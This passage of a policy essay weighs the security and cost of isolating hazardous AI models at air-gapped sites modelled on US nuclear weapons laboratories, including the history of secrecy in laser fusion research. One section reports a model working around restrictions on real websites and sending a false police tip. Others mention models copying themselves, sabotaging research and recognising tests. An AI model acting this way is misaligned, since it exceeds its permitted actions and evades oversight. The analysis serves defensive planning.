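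No one is publicly known to have reached the weapons computers over the internet, which supports isolation as a defence against outsiders. But attackers are getting better tools. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported in December 2026 that officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. If any of those networks turns out to have been air-gapped, the case for isolation will be weaker.

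Anthropic says that AI now lets a lone operator run a hacking campaign on the scale of a state's (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). RAND's security levels assume that attackers with few resources have modest abilities. If that is no longer true, a site built to stop criminals may face attacks that its designers expected only from governments.

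### How ASC compares with Level 5

There is no public rating of the weapons computers on RAND's scale. The comparison below is an inference from the published rules, mostly Livermore's.

| What RAND asks for at Level 5 | What ASC sites provide |
|---|---|
| A completely isolated network, with nearly all work done in person | No internet connection, but staff at other laboratories log in over encrypted lines |
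| Protection equal to that for the most restricted Top Secret information | Protection for Secret Restricted Data; users need a Q clearance, which takes the same depth of investigation as Top Secret |
| Nobody works with the system alone | Some users have a classified workstation in their own office |
| At most 50 gigabytes out a month, approved by several people | Mostly text files, after two reviews; no publicly known monthly limit |
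| Software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Livermore maintains the operating system, but users also bring in open-source packages |
| Hardware that a highly trusted source has vetted | Machines from commercial manufacturers; little public information on vetting |
| No phones or other unauthorised devices nearby | A ban, with repeated lapses at Livermore |

ASC comes closest to meeting RAND's demands on the network, which AI companies find hardest to meet because they sell access to their models online. It falls furthest short on limiting what one person can do alone. The weapons laboratories have a good reason for this, since many people need the codes every day and a rule against working alone would slow them all down. A site with a few dozen users could be stricter.

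ASC's network also includes long-distance lines between sites. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryptors from different suppliers on every line between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. They do not know whether a long-distance line can withstand the most capable states even with this protection. A hazardous model that stayed in one building would not need such a line.

### The hardware, and the company that trained the model

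ASC buys its supercomputers from commercial manufacturers, and a foreign intelligence service could tamper with a part before it arrives. AI chips are a particular worry. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the ordinary processor beside them to keep their memory private, and that commercial security designs are not designed to stop attackers with physical access to the chip. Better protection takes years to develop, so a buyer has to ask for it long before placing an order.

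The air gap would prevent a tampered chip from sending the model's weights over the internet. The chip could still corrupt results or fail at a chosen moment. Either would be serious in a weapons calculation, but for a hazardous model they would matter less than theft of the weights.

The company that trained the model is a bigger problem, because isolation at a laboratory would not protect the model there. The laboratories wrote the weapons codes themselves on their own closed machines, but an AI model would arrive after months on a company's computers. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that as the laboratories get harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target their partners.

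Those partners are not well protected against states. RAND assessed OpenAI and Anthropic as at or just below Level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report of December 2026. Another summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both companies below Level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND did not have access to its internal systems. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer's did.

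No one had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day was permanently leaked.

If the company kept a backup, the model would stay at Level 3, however secure the closed site was. Even if the company deleted everything, its staff would still know how to train the model again. In a later report, RAND extends its levels to this know-how. It considers know-how far harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. To protect a model from the start, the government would also have to guard the computers that train it, as Aschenbrenner proposes.

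### Theft by an insider

An air gap does not stop insiders, and most of the known losses at the weapons laboratories began with them. The size of a model's weights does make them harder for an insider to steal. A one-terabyte model is more than a thousand times as large as everything on Wen Ho Lee's ten tapes, and that much data is hard to take from a network of diskless workstations. Size does not hinder the people who run the storage, since the weights of o3 fit in a few briefcases when they were brought to Los Alamos.

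RAND's main remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights. Even at Level 3, it would let no more than 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and no more than 20 make copies. Some of its specialists insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this was neither necessary nor practical. The disagreement is easier to settle at a site that only runs a finished model, because most scientists there would type questions to the model and never work with the weights directly.

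Both RAND and the task force want a second person present when anyone touches it. The task force's draft requires two fully vetted people in the protected area at all times and a constant escort for anyone else. This would have hindered Lee and the archivist, who both worked alone. It would not stop two people who agreed to steal together, although changing the pairs regularly makes that harder to arrange. The weapons laboratories already have two people review outgoing files, so requiring two people in the storage room would be a modest change.

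### Misuse by a cleared user

A user can also do harm without stealing the model, by asking it for something dangerous. The weapons laboratories have less experience with this threat, because a weapons code is harder to misuse than a conversational model.

A simulation code calculates only the case that its user sets up, so the laboratory can control what people learn from it by controlling the input files. The user of an AI model needs only a question, so a chemist who has permission to ask about explosives can also ask about viruses without first being given a file.

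So a site for a hazardous model would have to apply the need-to-know rule to each question. It could ask users to register a project and compare their questions with it. Forty users each asking 50 questions a day would produce 2,000, which is too many for one reviewer to read carefully but manageable for a small team with software to sort them. RAND's security levels include monitoring and blocking suspicious questions from Level 3 upwards. RAND also warns that defences specific to AI are new and less reliable than ordinary security.

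Isolation helps indirectly against misuse, because the operators know who every user is and a blocked user cannot return under a false name, as someone could on a public service. But a background check only looks for signs that a person is untrustworthy, and some people with clearances have done harm. If one answer could help kill a great many people, the site would need to refuse some questions no matter who asked them.

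### When training merges compartments

Training a model on secret documents could also breach the compartments that separate them. During training, each document slightly changes numbers throughout the model, so no section of the finished file belongs to any one document. If the training data included both Sigma 15 reports, on the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and Sigma 20 reports, on improvised bombs, anyone allowed to question the model might get information from either.

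A model trained on two compartmented sets of data might combine them into a conclusion that appears in neither set and that no official has reviewed. The safe rule would be to admit only people with access to every compartment in the training data, which could leave very few users. This is an inference from how models learn.

The alternative is to keep the secrets out of the weights. A search program finds relevant documents that a scientist has permission to read and passes them to a model trained on unclassified text, which writes an answer from them. The materials scientist at Livermore would get an answer based on her own laboratory's measurements and whatever Los Alamos had agreed to share. If she lost access to a document, her next search would leave it out. If the model had been trained on that document, the laboratory would have to retrain the model without it to be certain of removing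 it.

The search method protects secret documents only if their file permissions are correct. If someone sets a permission wrongly, the program will find the exposed document much faster than a curious colleague would. A model that reads a few documents at a time will also miss patterns that show up only across thousands of them, and finding such patterns is a large part of the reason to train on secret data. Still, the search method seems the better choice for most questions about weapons, because it leaves decisions about access with the people who own the files.

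Isolation would do little to stop the dangers of a model that was hazardous when it left the company. Its dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology came from published science and is already in the weights, so the site would have to treat the whole model as one compartment.

### Answers that leave the building

RAND's limit on outgoing data works because model weights are large. A limit low enough to keep the weights in would still let out a great many dangerous recipes, since 50 gigabytes holds 25 million pages of text at about 2,000 characters a page. Even if reviewers caught every dangerous file, a scientist could remember an answer and leave with it.

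A model's answer can be dangerous by itself. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI have separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects information online. According to Faisal, the National Security Agency on 2 December called such discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Someone who learned how to exploit these weaknesses might be able to do so without access to the models.

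A closed site could keep a finding like this from criminals and foreign spies for a while. But the repair has to be made on millions of computers outside the site, and the people who run them need to know that something is wrong. The agency and eight technology companies handled this by urging everyone to switch to newer encryption without disclosing the discoveries. A closed site would need someone with the authority to make such a decision quickly, and the ordinary process for declassifying nuclear data is not designed for speed.

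### A model that acts on other computers

Isolation works best against a model that acts on outside systems, because such a model needs a connection, which an air gap removes.

Anthropic found in 2026 that restrictions short of isolation are hard to rely on. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published that October, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case, which Fortune also reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

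That decision is good evidence for isolating models during tests, because Anthropic disconnected them despite strong commercial reasons to keep them online. Anthropic did not disconnect the models that its customers use, so the decision does not show that models in daily use should be isolated too.

A model behind an air gap could still act on anything else on its network. On ASC's classified network, that would include weapons codes, simulation results and machines at several sites. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider. Many defences against spies would also work against such a model, but their first draft includes none designed specifically for one. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research into a model's attacks on its own host computers among the field's ten most cost-effective priorities.

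The simplest precaution would be to keep a hazardous model on its own machine and prevent it from running programs. Sandia's standalone computers show that a weapons laboratory can work this way. A scientific model that only answers questions would be nearly as useful under these restrictions.

The model could still affect the outside world through people. If scientists ask it to write software and then move that software to an open machine, the software will run with an internet connection. A program is text, and reviewers at Livermore check whether text is classified, not whether it is safe to run. A site would therefore need to test any software the model wrote before letting it out. Advice poses the same problem, since a person who follows it can take actions that the isolated model cannot.

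### When an equal model is public

These measures do little if people outside can download an equally dangerous model. RAND notes that once a model's weights are public, securing any particular copy has no value. The same reasoning applies when the public model is a different one with the same abilities. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are released, which makes publication hard to undo.

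Isolating a model with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models may no longer keep those abilities from criminals. In September 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had hacking abilities in the same class and weak safeguards (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic gains from making a rival look dangerous, but it had no commercial reason to exaggerate how well a free model compares with its own.

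No one has a good measurement of how long a lead over open-weight models lasts. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models, and researchers say the gap between China and the United States is closing, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). A general-purpose model could lose its lead in the five or six months that a newly recruited scientist would probably wait for a Q clearance.

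The lead may last longer for some models. If open-weight models progress partly through distillation, a model that outsiders have never been able to query will be harder to catch up with. A model trained on records of nuclear tests would keep its advantage for as long as those records stayed secret, which could be decades. Isolation therefore suits a model with secret training data much better than one that is only ahead of its competitors. For the second kind, a lead of a few months might still be useful if somebody used the time to develop a vaccine or repair software.

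### Does any model need this yet?

For biological weapons, the most direct evidence is a trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 and describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Earlier studies of novices in a real laboratory had ten or fewer participants or were very short. This trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together resemble laboratory work with viruses. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

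About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

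The trial is reassuring about the models it tested, which did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is less informative about people who already have some training, who may lack knowledge rather than hands-on skill. The models are also more than a year old now. Since then, AI has gone from being a useful assistant in mathematics to solving famous open problems, so the result is a weak guide to how much the best models of late 2026 could help a novice.

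Companies have been more cautious about their own products. According to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, it judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

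The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. One reason to share this doubt is that Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic also has an interest in the test results, since a model over the higher threshold would be harder to sell.

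On this evidence, no public model clearly needs to be kept at a closed government site because of its biology capabilities. The unreleased models that found the weaknesses in encryption are better candidates for isolation. They can apparently do something harmful that no public model is known to do, and the isolation could be temporary because the danger should shrink as people replace the vulnerable encryption. There is no public sign that either company has moved its model to a government site.

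## How much usefulness would a scientific model lose?

Moving a scientific model behind an air gap would make it less useful in six main ways. Fewer people could use it. It would have no live access to scientific literature or outside tools, and no direct link to most experiments. Updates would arrive late, results would have to wait for a reviewer, and the site's computers could handle only a limited number of questions. The weapons laboratories already work under most of these limits, and their experience suggests that having fewer users would reduce the model's usefulness the most.

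### Fewer users

Most scientists who wanted to use the model would never get access. Under the weapons laboratories' rules, they would need US citizenship, a Q clearance, which probably takes five or six months to get, and a job that requires using the model.

The laboratories struggle to find enough people even for their own work. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of the computing that the weapons programme will need after El Capitan, describes attracting and keeping talented staff as "perhaps the most significant challenge" facing the laboratories. Few US citizens enter graduate programmes in science and engineering, and a growing share of American doctorates in computer science goes to foreign students. New recruits also take a long time to become productive, partly because they must wait for a clearance.

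Low pay, as well as secrecy, makes hiring difficult. The National Academies quote a 2020 Energy Department report that found a strong computer science graduate could earn more than $300,000 a year at a large internet company, and a leading researcher over a million. National laboratories pay a fraction of that. The report covered the department's science laboratories in general, where most computing work is unclassified, so clearances cannot explain the pay gap. A closed site would have the same difficulty with pay and a smaller pool of applicants.

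Losing users also means losing critics and unexpected ideas. In 1995 a National Academies committee reviewing the department's secrecy rules argued that nobody can tell in advance where a valuable idea will come from. Limiting how many people have access can therefore seriously harm progress, even if the excluded people are no better than those with access.

### Literature, tools and experiments

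A weapons code can work without the latest journals because its developers add new physics to it over many years. A scientific model depends much more on current journals, because its training text ends at a certain date and someone has to supply anything published later.

The loss of access to new papers and databases looks fairly easy to reduce. At Livermore a file can reach the secure side in about 15 minutes, so a site could copy new material every night and let the model search the copies. Outside tools are harder to replace, because many scientific databases and programs run only on their owners' servers, which a model behind an air gap could not query. The site could install some of these tools itself if the owners agreed, but its staff would then have to maintain them.

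The weapons laboratories keep most of their contact with experiments because they run the most important ones themselves. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, for example, fires 192 laser beams at a small capsule of fusion fuel. These experiments are scarce, so researchers first explore many possible designs in simulations, as *Cracking the Fusion Code(s)* (Science & Technology Review, 2025) explains. They then use the experimental measurements to correct the simulation codes.

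A model for biology or chemistry would mostly need experiments in outside laboratories. Results could come in quickly, but every suggestion from the model would have to pass a review before leaving the site. Suppose an automated laboratory could test a suggestion in an hour and the review took a day. Fifty rounds would then take more than seven weeks instead of about two days. The site could build its own laboratories, but only for a few fields.

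### Older models on scarce computers

The o3 model on Venado was already behind OpenAI's best when Los Alamos announced it. Such delays matter less for a weapons code. McCoy and colleagues recall that routine three-dimensional simulation came about 15 years after the first demonstration. A code that arrives six months late is therefore still nearly up to date.

AI changes much faster. In 2023, the National Academies described "frequent technological surprises" in AI and urged the NNSA to keep track of them. Staff at a closed site would have to bring in each useful advance, test it and adapt it to their own machines, and might still be working on one when the next appeared.

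Computing power is also short. Livermore's capacity grew roughly 50-million-fold in 30 years, yet the National Academies expected demand across the weapons laboratories to exceed all planned upgrades, even with El Capitan. They noted that one very large calculation can occupy a machine of that class for weeks or months. If a popular AI model shared the machine, its users would compete for computing time with the people running weapons codes. On Venado, some open research projects lost their place when the machine moved.

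Buying more machines would help, but the government can't always buy the best ones, because the largest cloud companies design advanced hardware for their own data centres and do not sell it. These companies also have more influence than the NNSA over what manufacturers develop. Even when a manufacturer wants the government's business, its engineers usually can't see the classified programs and have to work with simpler stand-ins. A single company was assembling all the American machines in El Capitan's class, so a problem at that company could delay every laboratory at once.

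Some of this has probably improved since 2023. The NNSA now has a classified cloud with Amazon Web Services, which may give it access to hardware it could not have bought.

### Results that wait for a reviewer

At Livermore, two people must read a text file before it can leave the secure side. The 1995 committee's figures give a rough idea of the labour this takes. The department estimated that it held 280 million classified pages, and the committee calculated that reviewing them all by the usual methods would take almost 9,000 person-years (National Academies). That is about 135 pages per reviewer per working day.

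Suppose 100 scientists each wanted to take 20 pages of a model's answers out of the site every day. At the same speed, the site would need about 15 full-time reviewers, or 30 if two people read every page. A government that could afford a supercomputer could afford to hire them, but they would need expertise in the model's subjects. This estimate is rough because the department's page count was very uncertain, and old weapons documents may be easier or harder to judge than a model's answers.

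The reviewers' caution would probably cost more than their salaries. According to the committee, reviewers have an incentive to classify too much because they can release information later but can't take it back. The department estimated that its secrecy system directly cost nearly $100 million a year. The committee thought the indirect cost, in lost productivity and public accountability, was probably several times larger, but admitted this was very hard to measure.

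Institutions also tend to become more cautious after a scare. Speakers at a workshop whose proceedings were published by Harvard's Belfer Center generally agreed that the allegations of Chinese spying in the late 1990s had nearly halted the department's progress towards openness. A site for a hazardous model might start with sensible rules and tighten them after its first lost file, even if the file was unimportant.

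### What secrecy cost laser fusion

Research on inertial confinement fusion is perhaps the best test of how large these losses are in total, because the government kept part of it secret for about thirty years and then opened most of it. Researchers in this field try to release energy by crushing a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A laser or particle beam heats the capsule's outer shell, which flies outwards and pushes the rest inwards, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. If the collapse is almost perfectly symmetrical, fusion starts in a hot spot at the centre and spreads through the colder fuel around it.

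American researchers have mostly used a variant called indirect drive. The laser heats the inside of a small metal case around the capsule, and the case gives off X-rays that crush the fuel. The fuel heats, implodes and burns by the same basic physics as in a nuclear weapon, so the government classified much of the "target physics", which covers the capsule's design and behaviour.

Livermore had a secret laser fusion programme by 1963, and its leaders predicted that it would break even by 1973, according to *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024). In 1974 a private company, KMS Fusion, announced that it had produced fusion neutrons with a laser, and promised electricity for the grid within ten years. Its results fell far short of its simulations. In a talk reported by Scienceline (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein blamed the failure of this early effort partly on government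 secrecy, but also on fierce rivalries and the limits of the technology.

By 1990 the government had spent about $2.5 billion on inertial confinement fusion (ICF), and the field employed roughly 1,250 scientists and engineers. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990), written for Congress by a committee of 17 scientists, concluded that secrecy beyond what was needed to hinder the spread of nuclear weapons "impedes the progress of ICF research". The committee said this excess secrecy kept the group of people who could contribute to the work and criticise it too small and too uniform, and limited the part that universities, companies and foreign scientists could play. It believed that this was already slowing both the military and the energy research.

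This is strong testimony, because the committee had visited most of the laboratories and could compare open and secret work. But the committee did not estimate how long secrecy had delayed the research. It gave its highest priority to other matters, above all an early demonstration of ignition, the point at which the fuel's own reactions keep it burning. It also described delays unrelated to secrecy. Nova, Livermore's main fusion laser, reached its design energy several years late because of faulty glass and a lack of money.

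The secret programme had also made progress. In *Progress Toward Ignition and Burn Propagation in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Lindl, McCrory and Campbell (1992) describe ten years of significant advances, many of them in classified programmes that the government had only recently opened. All three ran fusion research at Livermore or Rochester, so they had reason to present it favourably, but other physicists could now check the results.

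### What changed after declassification

The Department of Energy declassified most of the remaining capsule designs on 7 December 1993, a decision that had taken more than three years. A department spokesperson called it the most contentious classification issue since the programme began, according to a fusion newsletter of the time, *Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget*. The department's classification officials had for years been willing to relax the rules, but State Department officials who worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had resisted.

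Japanese researchers had been publishing their capsule designs for years. American scientists could not discuss theirs with foreign colleagues or with Americans who lacked the right clearance, and the department had barred some of these scientists from international conferences. In its announcement, the department acknowledged that foreign publications often duplicated earlier American results that it had kept secret (*Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program*, Physics Today, 1994). By then, secrecy was not keeping the information from foreign researchers, who were spending effort on work that had already been done.

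The department claimed that the secret share of the research had fallen from 70 per cent to 20 per cent. Steve Dean, president of the advocacy group Fusion Power Associates, called the first figure a "gross exaggeration". The department did not release LASNEX, the main design code, or the details of a series of experiments that had used radiation from underground nuclear explosions.

Outsiders could soon read more about the research and take part in more of it. *Development of the indirect-drive approach to inertial confinement fusion* (Lindl, 1995), a long public review, set out the physics and the calculations behind the case for NIF. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) found that universities had been joining the work "at a modest but increasing rate" since declassification. Livermore was giving about 10 per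 cent of Nova's shots free to university scientists who submitted brief proposals. Similar programmes at Nova and other facilities involved more than 100 graduate students and about $5 million.

Declassification probably explains much of the wider participation, because the old rules had directly kept some of these people out. Its role in the faster progress is harder to establish. The United States had stopped nuclear testing a year before declassification, which made fusion experiments far more valuable to the weapons programme. In 1994 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, judged NIF the "most scientifically valuable" of the proposals for maintaining weapons without tests. The government might have built NIF even if the capsule designs had stayed secret. Larger lasers and better simulations may also have contributed to the progress.

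Openness did not bring quick success either. The 1990 committee thought the United States could achieve ignition by the end of the decade. On 5 December 2022, almost exactly 29 years after the declassification, NIF for the first time produced more fusion energy than its laser delivered, according to Nuclear News' *Current and former LLNL staffers plan for inertial fusion energy* (2022). Secrecy therefore cannot have been the main obstacle to ignition.

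The government had earlier kept its magnetic fusion research secret too. A physicist recalls in Inference that he needed a clearance to attend a seminar on it at Los Alamos. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union presented their work at a conference in Geneva in the 1950s, he writes, "the Russians had more to teach us than we them". Cleared users of an isolated AI model could fall behind in the same way without knowing it, especially if outsiders found better methods for using similar models.

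### An illustrative estimate

There is no good measurement of how much benefit a scientific model would keep behind an air gap, but a simple calculation shows which losses matter most. All three inputs below are assumptions:

- The site admits 10 per cent of the people who would otherwise use the model.
- 60 per cent of their tasks can still be done without outside connections.
- The site's older model is worth 70 per cent as much as a current one.

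The benefit that remains is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.042, or 4.2 per cent of what the model would provide if it were open to everyone. The number of users matters most, because it has the most room to improve:

| What the site improves | Benefit that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2% |
| The model is always current | 6% |
| All tasks survive disconnection | 7% |
| Both of these | 10% |
| Everyone who wants to use the model gets in | 42% |

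A site with perfect tools and a current model would still lose 90 per cent of the benefit if it turned away 90 per cent of the users. Admitting everyone would recover far more of that benefit but defeat the site's purpose.

Even 10 per cent may be too high. If 100,000 scientists wanted to use the model and the site admitted 40, it would keep less than 0.02 per cent of the benefit. RAND's advice to limit access applies mainly to the weights, so a site could admit more than 40 users without exposing the weights to more people. But more users would still create more questions to monitor and more chances for misuse.

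The estimate also leaves out the losses from review and scarce computing power. If each removed a fifth of the remaining benefit, the benefit would fall from 4.2 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

The estimate treats every user's problems as equally valuable, so it is too low if the cleared users have the most important ones. Suppose the 10 per cent who are cleared account for half of the model's potential value, because they work on vaccines or on weaknesses in widely used software. The site would then keep 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 21 per cent, of that potential value. Clearance alone would not select these people, because it tests whether applicants are trustworthy, not whether their research is important. The managers would have to choose the projects first, then clear the people who could carry them out.

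People with access to a restricted code can also use it on behalf of people without access. LASNEX and a newer Livermore code, HYDRA, remain under export control, and a 2022 workshop on fusion energy recommended studying how to give researchers secure access to such codes, according to the Department of Energy's *IFE Basic Research Needs Summary*. Livermore staff will use the laboratory's design codes to help Inertia, a private fusion company, develop its fuel capsules, according to the American Nuclear Society's *LLNL and Inertia sign R&D partnership agreements*. Similarly, one cleared scientist could question an AI model for a whole hospital or university department, though the answers would still have to pass a review.

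### When isolation would pay

Isolation is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than the benefit it gives up. To find the expected harm prevented, multiply the fall in the probability of a disaster by the harm the disaster would do. The break-even condition is therefore:

fall in probability × harm > benefit lost

Suppose a model would provide 100 units of benefit if it were open and 4.2 units if it were isolated. Isolation then loses 95.8 units. If isolation lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point, say from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, it is worthwhile only if the disaster would do more than 95.8 ÷ 0.01 = 9,580 units of harm, almost 96 times the benefit of the open model. A disaster that killed millions of people might well exceed this threshold if the model had modest uses, but perhaps not if it would cure several major diseases.

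The answer depends much more on the fall in probability than on how well the site is run:

| Benefit that remains | Harm needed if probability falls by 0.1 points | By 1 point | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 95,800 units | 9,580 units | 958 units |
| 21% | 79,000 units | 7,900 units | 790 units |

If isolation preserved five times as much of a model's benefit, the harm needed to justify it would fall by less than a fifth, because most of the benefit would still be lost. If isolation reduced the danger ten times as much, the harm needed would fall by nine-tenths. A government deciding whether to isolate a model should therefore put more effort into estimating how dangerous the model is, and how much isolation would help, than into refining the 4.2 per cent estimate of retained benefit.

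Public models affect both sides of the condition. Scientists the site turned away could still use them, so they would lose only the hazardous model's advantage over public ones. If public models already provided 80 of the 100 units, isolation would sacrifice at most 20, and it would be justified if it lowered the probability of disaster by one percentage point and the harm exceeded 2,000 units. But if a public model is nearly as useful as the hazardous one, it may also be nearly as dangerous, and then isolation would hardly lower the probability of disaster. Isolation makes most sense for a model that is much more dangerous than the public ones but only a little more useful.

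Temporary isolation is easier to justify. If the 100 units would arrive evenly over five years, six months behind an air gap would lose only 9.58 of them. Lowering the probability of harm by one percentage point would then justify the isolation if the harm exceeded 958 units and most of the danger fell within those six months. That could be true of a model that had found weaknesses in encryption, if people replaced the encryption quickly.

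The formula leaves out the cost of the site, which could be billions of dollars and should be added to the lost benefit. It also treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as equivalent to a larger chance of a smaller one. People who think a government should take special care to avoid the worst outcomes would isolate a model at a lower threshold.

The 1995 committee recommended a similar test for nuclear secrets. The benefits of keeping a subject secret should "clearly outweigh the costs", and those who want secrecy should have to justify it (National Academies). The committee wanted "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for a few subjects and little or none for the rest. This approach works for documents, which officials can sort by subject, and for a small model built for one dangerous task. It is much harder to apply to a general model, which holds safe and dangerous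 knowledge in the same weights.

### Work that can only happen inside

The estimate compares an isolated model with an open one, but some work cannot be done with an open model. A weapons scientist is not allowed to describe a real warhead to a model on the internet, so an isolated model that is a year out of date is still better than no model for that work.

Weapons physics is the clearest example. According to the Department of Energy, the annual reports on the condition of each American weapon rely heavily on simulation results. The simulation codes are secret, so an AI model that helped with this work would mostly benefit people who already have clearances. The site might therefore admit nearly everyone who needed the model, which would almost eliminate the largest loss in the estimate.

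However, this supports putting a copy of a model inside, not taking the model away from everyone else. Los Alamos could run o3 on secret data while the public kept using it. Only a model whose main uses are secret, such as one trained on nuclear test records, can stay entirely behind an air gap without people outside losing much.

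## Who can check what happens inside?

Nobody outside the weapons programme can repeat a weapons calculation, because the codes, the input files and most of the old test data are secret. In open science, people find many errors by trying to reproduce published results. The weapons laboratories instead have to compare their simulations with experiments, ask rival designers to look for mistakes, and let a few cleared outsiders examine the work. The public learns some of the reviewers' conclusions, but seldom how they reached them.

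### Checking a code against real weapons

Developers first have to show that a code solves its equations correctly. They can test it on a simple problem with a known exact answer, such as a blast wave spreading from a point, or repeat a calculation on a finer mesh to see whether the result changes. They then have to show that the equations describe a real weapon, which requires data.

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, but few were meant to check weapons already in service. Most served to develop new designs or study the effects of explosions, as the physicist David Hafemeister explained in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough for a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2007). Newer data come from weapons in the stockpile. Each year, technicians at Pantex took apart eleven warheads of each type and looked for corrosion, cracks and other changes. They could also reassemble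 a weapon without its nuclear material and test it to destruction. In other experiments, ordinary explosives crush a stand-in for the plutonium core while X-ray machines photograph it.

If developers have adjusted a code until it matches an old nuclear test, the match is weak evidence that the code is right. Correctly predicting a new experiment's result before the experiment is run is stronger evidence. But no experiment the laboratories now carry out reproduces a full nuclear explosion, so they can check the codes only piece by piece.

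Designers judge a whole weapon by comparing its margin with the uncertainty. A thermonuclear weapon has a primary, a small fission bomb, whose energy sets off a larger second stage, the secondary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a code predicts the primary will release 10 units of energy and the secondary needs at least 7. The margin is 3. If the combined uncertainty in these two figures is 1.5, the margin is twice the uncertainty, and the weapon should work. If the uncertainty is 4, the weapon might fail. A reviewer needs access to the code because an outsider who hears only that the margin is comfortable can't tell whether the designers underestimated the uncertainty.

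Test records alone cannot establish that a weapon is reliable. A weapon that worked only 90 per cent of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of ten). The NNSA has acknowledged, in a passage Hafemeister quotes, that it never had enough nuclear tests to calculate statistically how reliably a weapon reaches its predicted yield. Confidence in the weapons therefore rests heavily on expert judgement, so it matters a great deal who can question the experts.

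### The cleared reviewers

| Reviewer | Who chooses the people | What they may see | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other design laboratory | Managers at the laboratories and the NNSA | Secret designs, test data and calculations | Usually nothing |
| Annual assessment | The three laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command, each with their own staff | Everything relevant to the weapons they assess | The overall conclusion |
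| JASON | Members choose new members; the government commissions each study | Secret briefings and documents on the subject | Often an unclassified summary |
| National Academies | The Academies appoint a committee, usually at the request of Congress or an agency | Secret briefings, if the study needs them | A public report, sometimes with a secret annex |
| GAO | GAO assigns its own staff, usually after a request from Congress | Budgets, schedules and, with the right clearance, secret records | A public report, with sensitive details removed |
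| Inspector general | The president nominates the inspector general, who assigns staff or hires a firm | The department's records and computer systems | A report, or only a summary |

The two design laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, have a reason to find each other's mistakes because they compete for money and for new warheads. For example, both submitted designs for a proposed weapon called the Reliable Replacement Warhead. In March 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's cautious proposal, based on a design that had been through nuclear tests, over a more inventive one from Los Alamos that had not. Sandia has no rival of this kind, because no other laboratory does the same engineering work.

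This kind of review is limited because the same agency funds both design laboratories and their scientists share many methods. After studying the replacement warhead, JASON concluded that making the case for confidence in any such weapon "will require a new peer review process", according to *Report reviews warhead design* (2007), a newspaper account. JASON apparently considered the existing reviews inadequate for a warhead that nobody intended to test.

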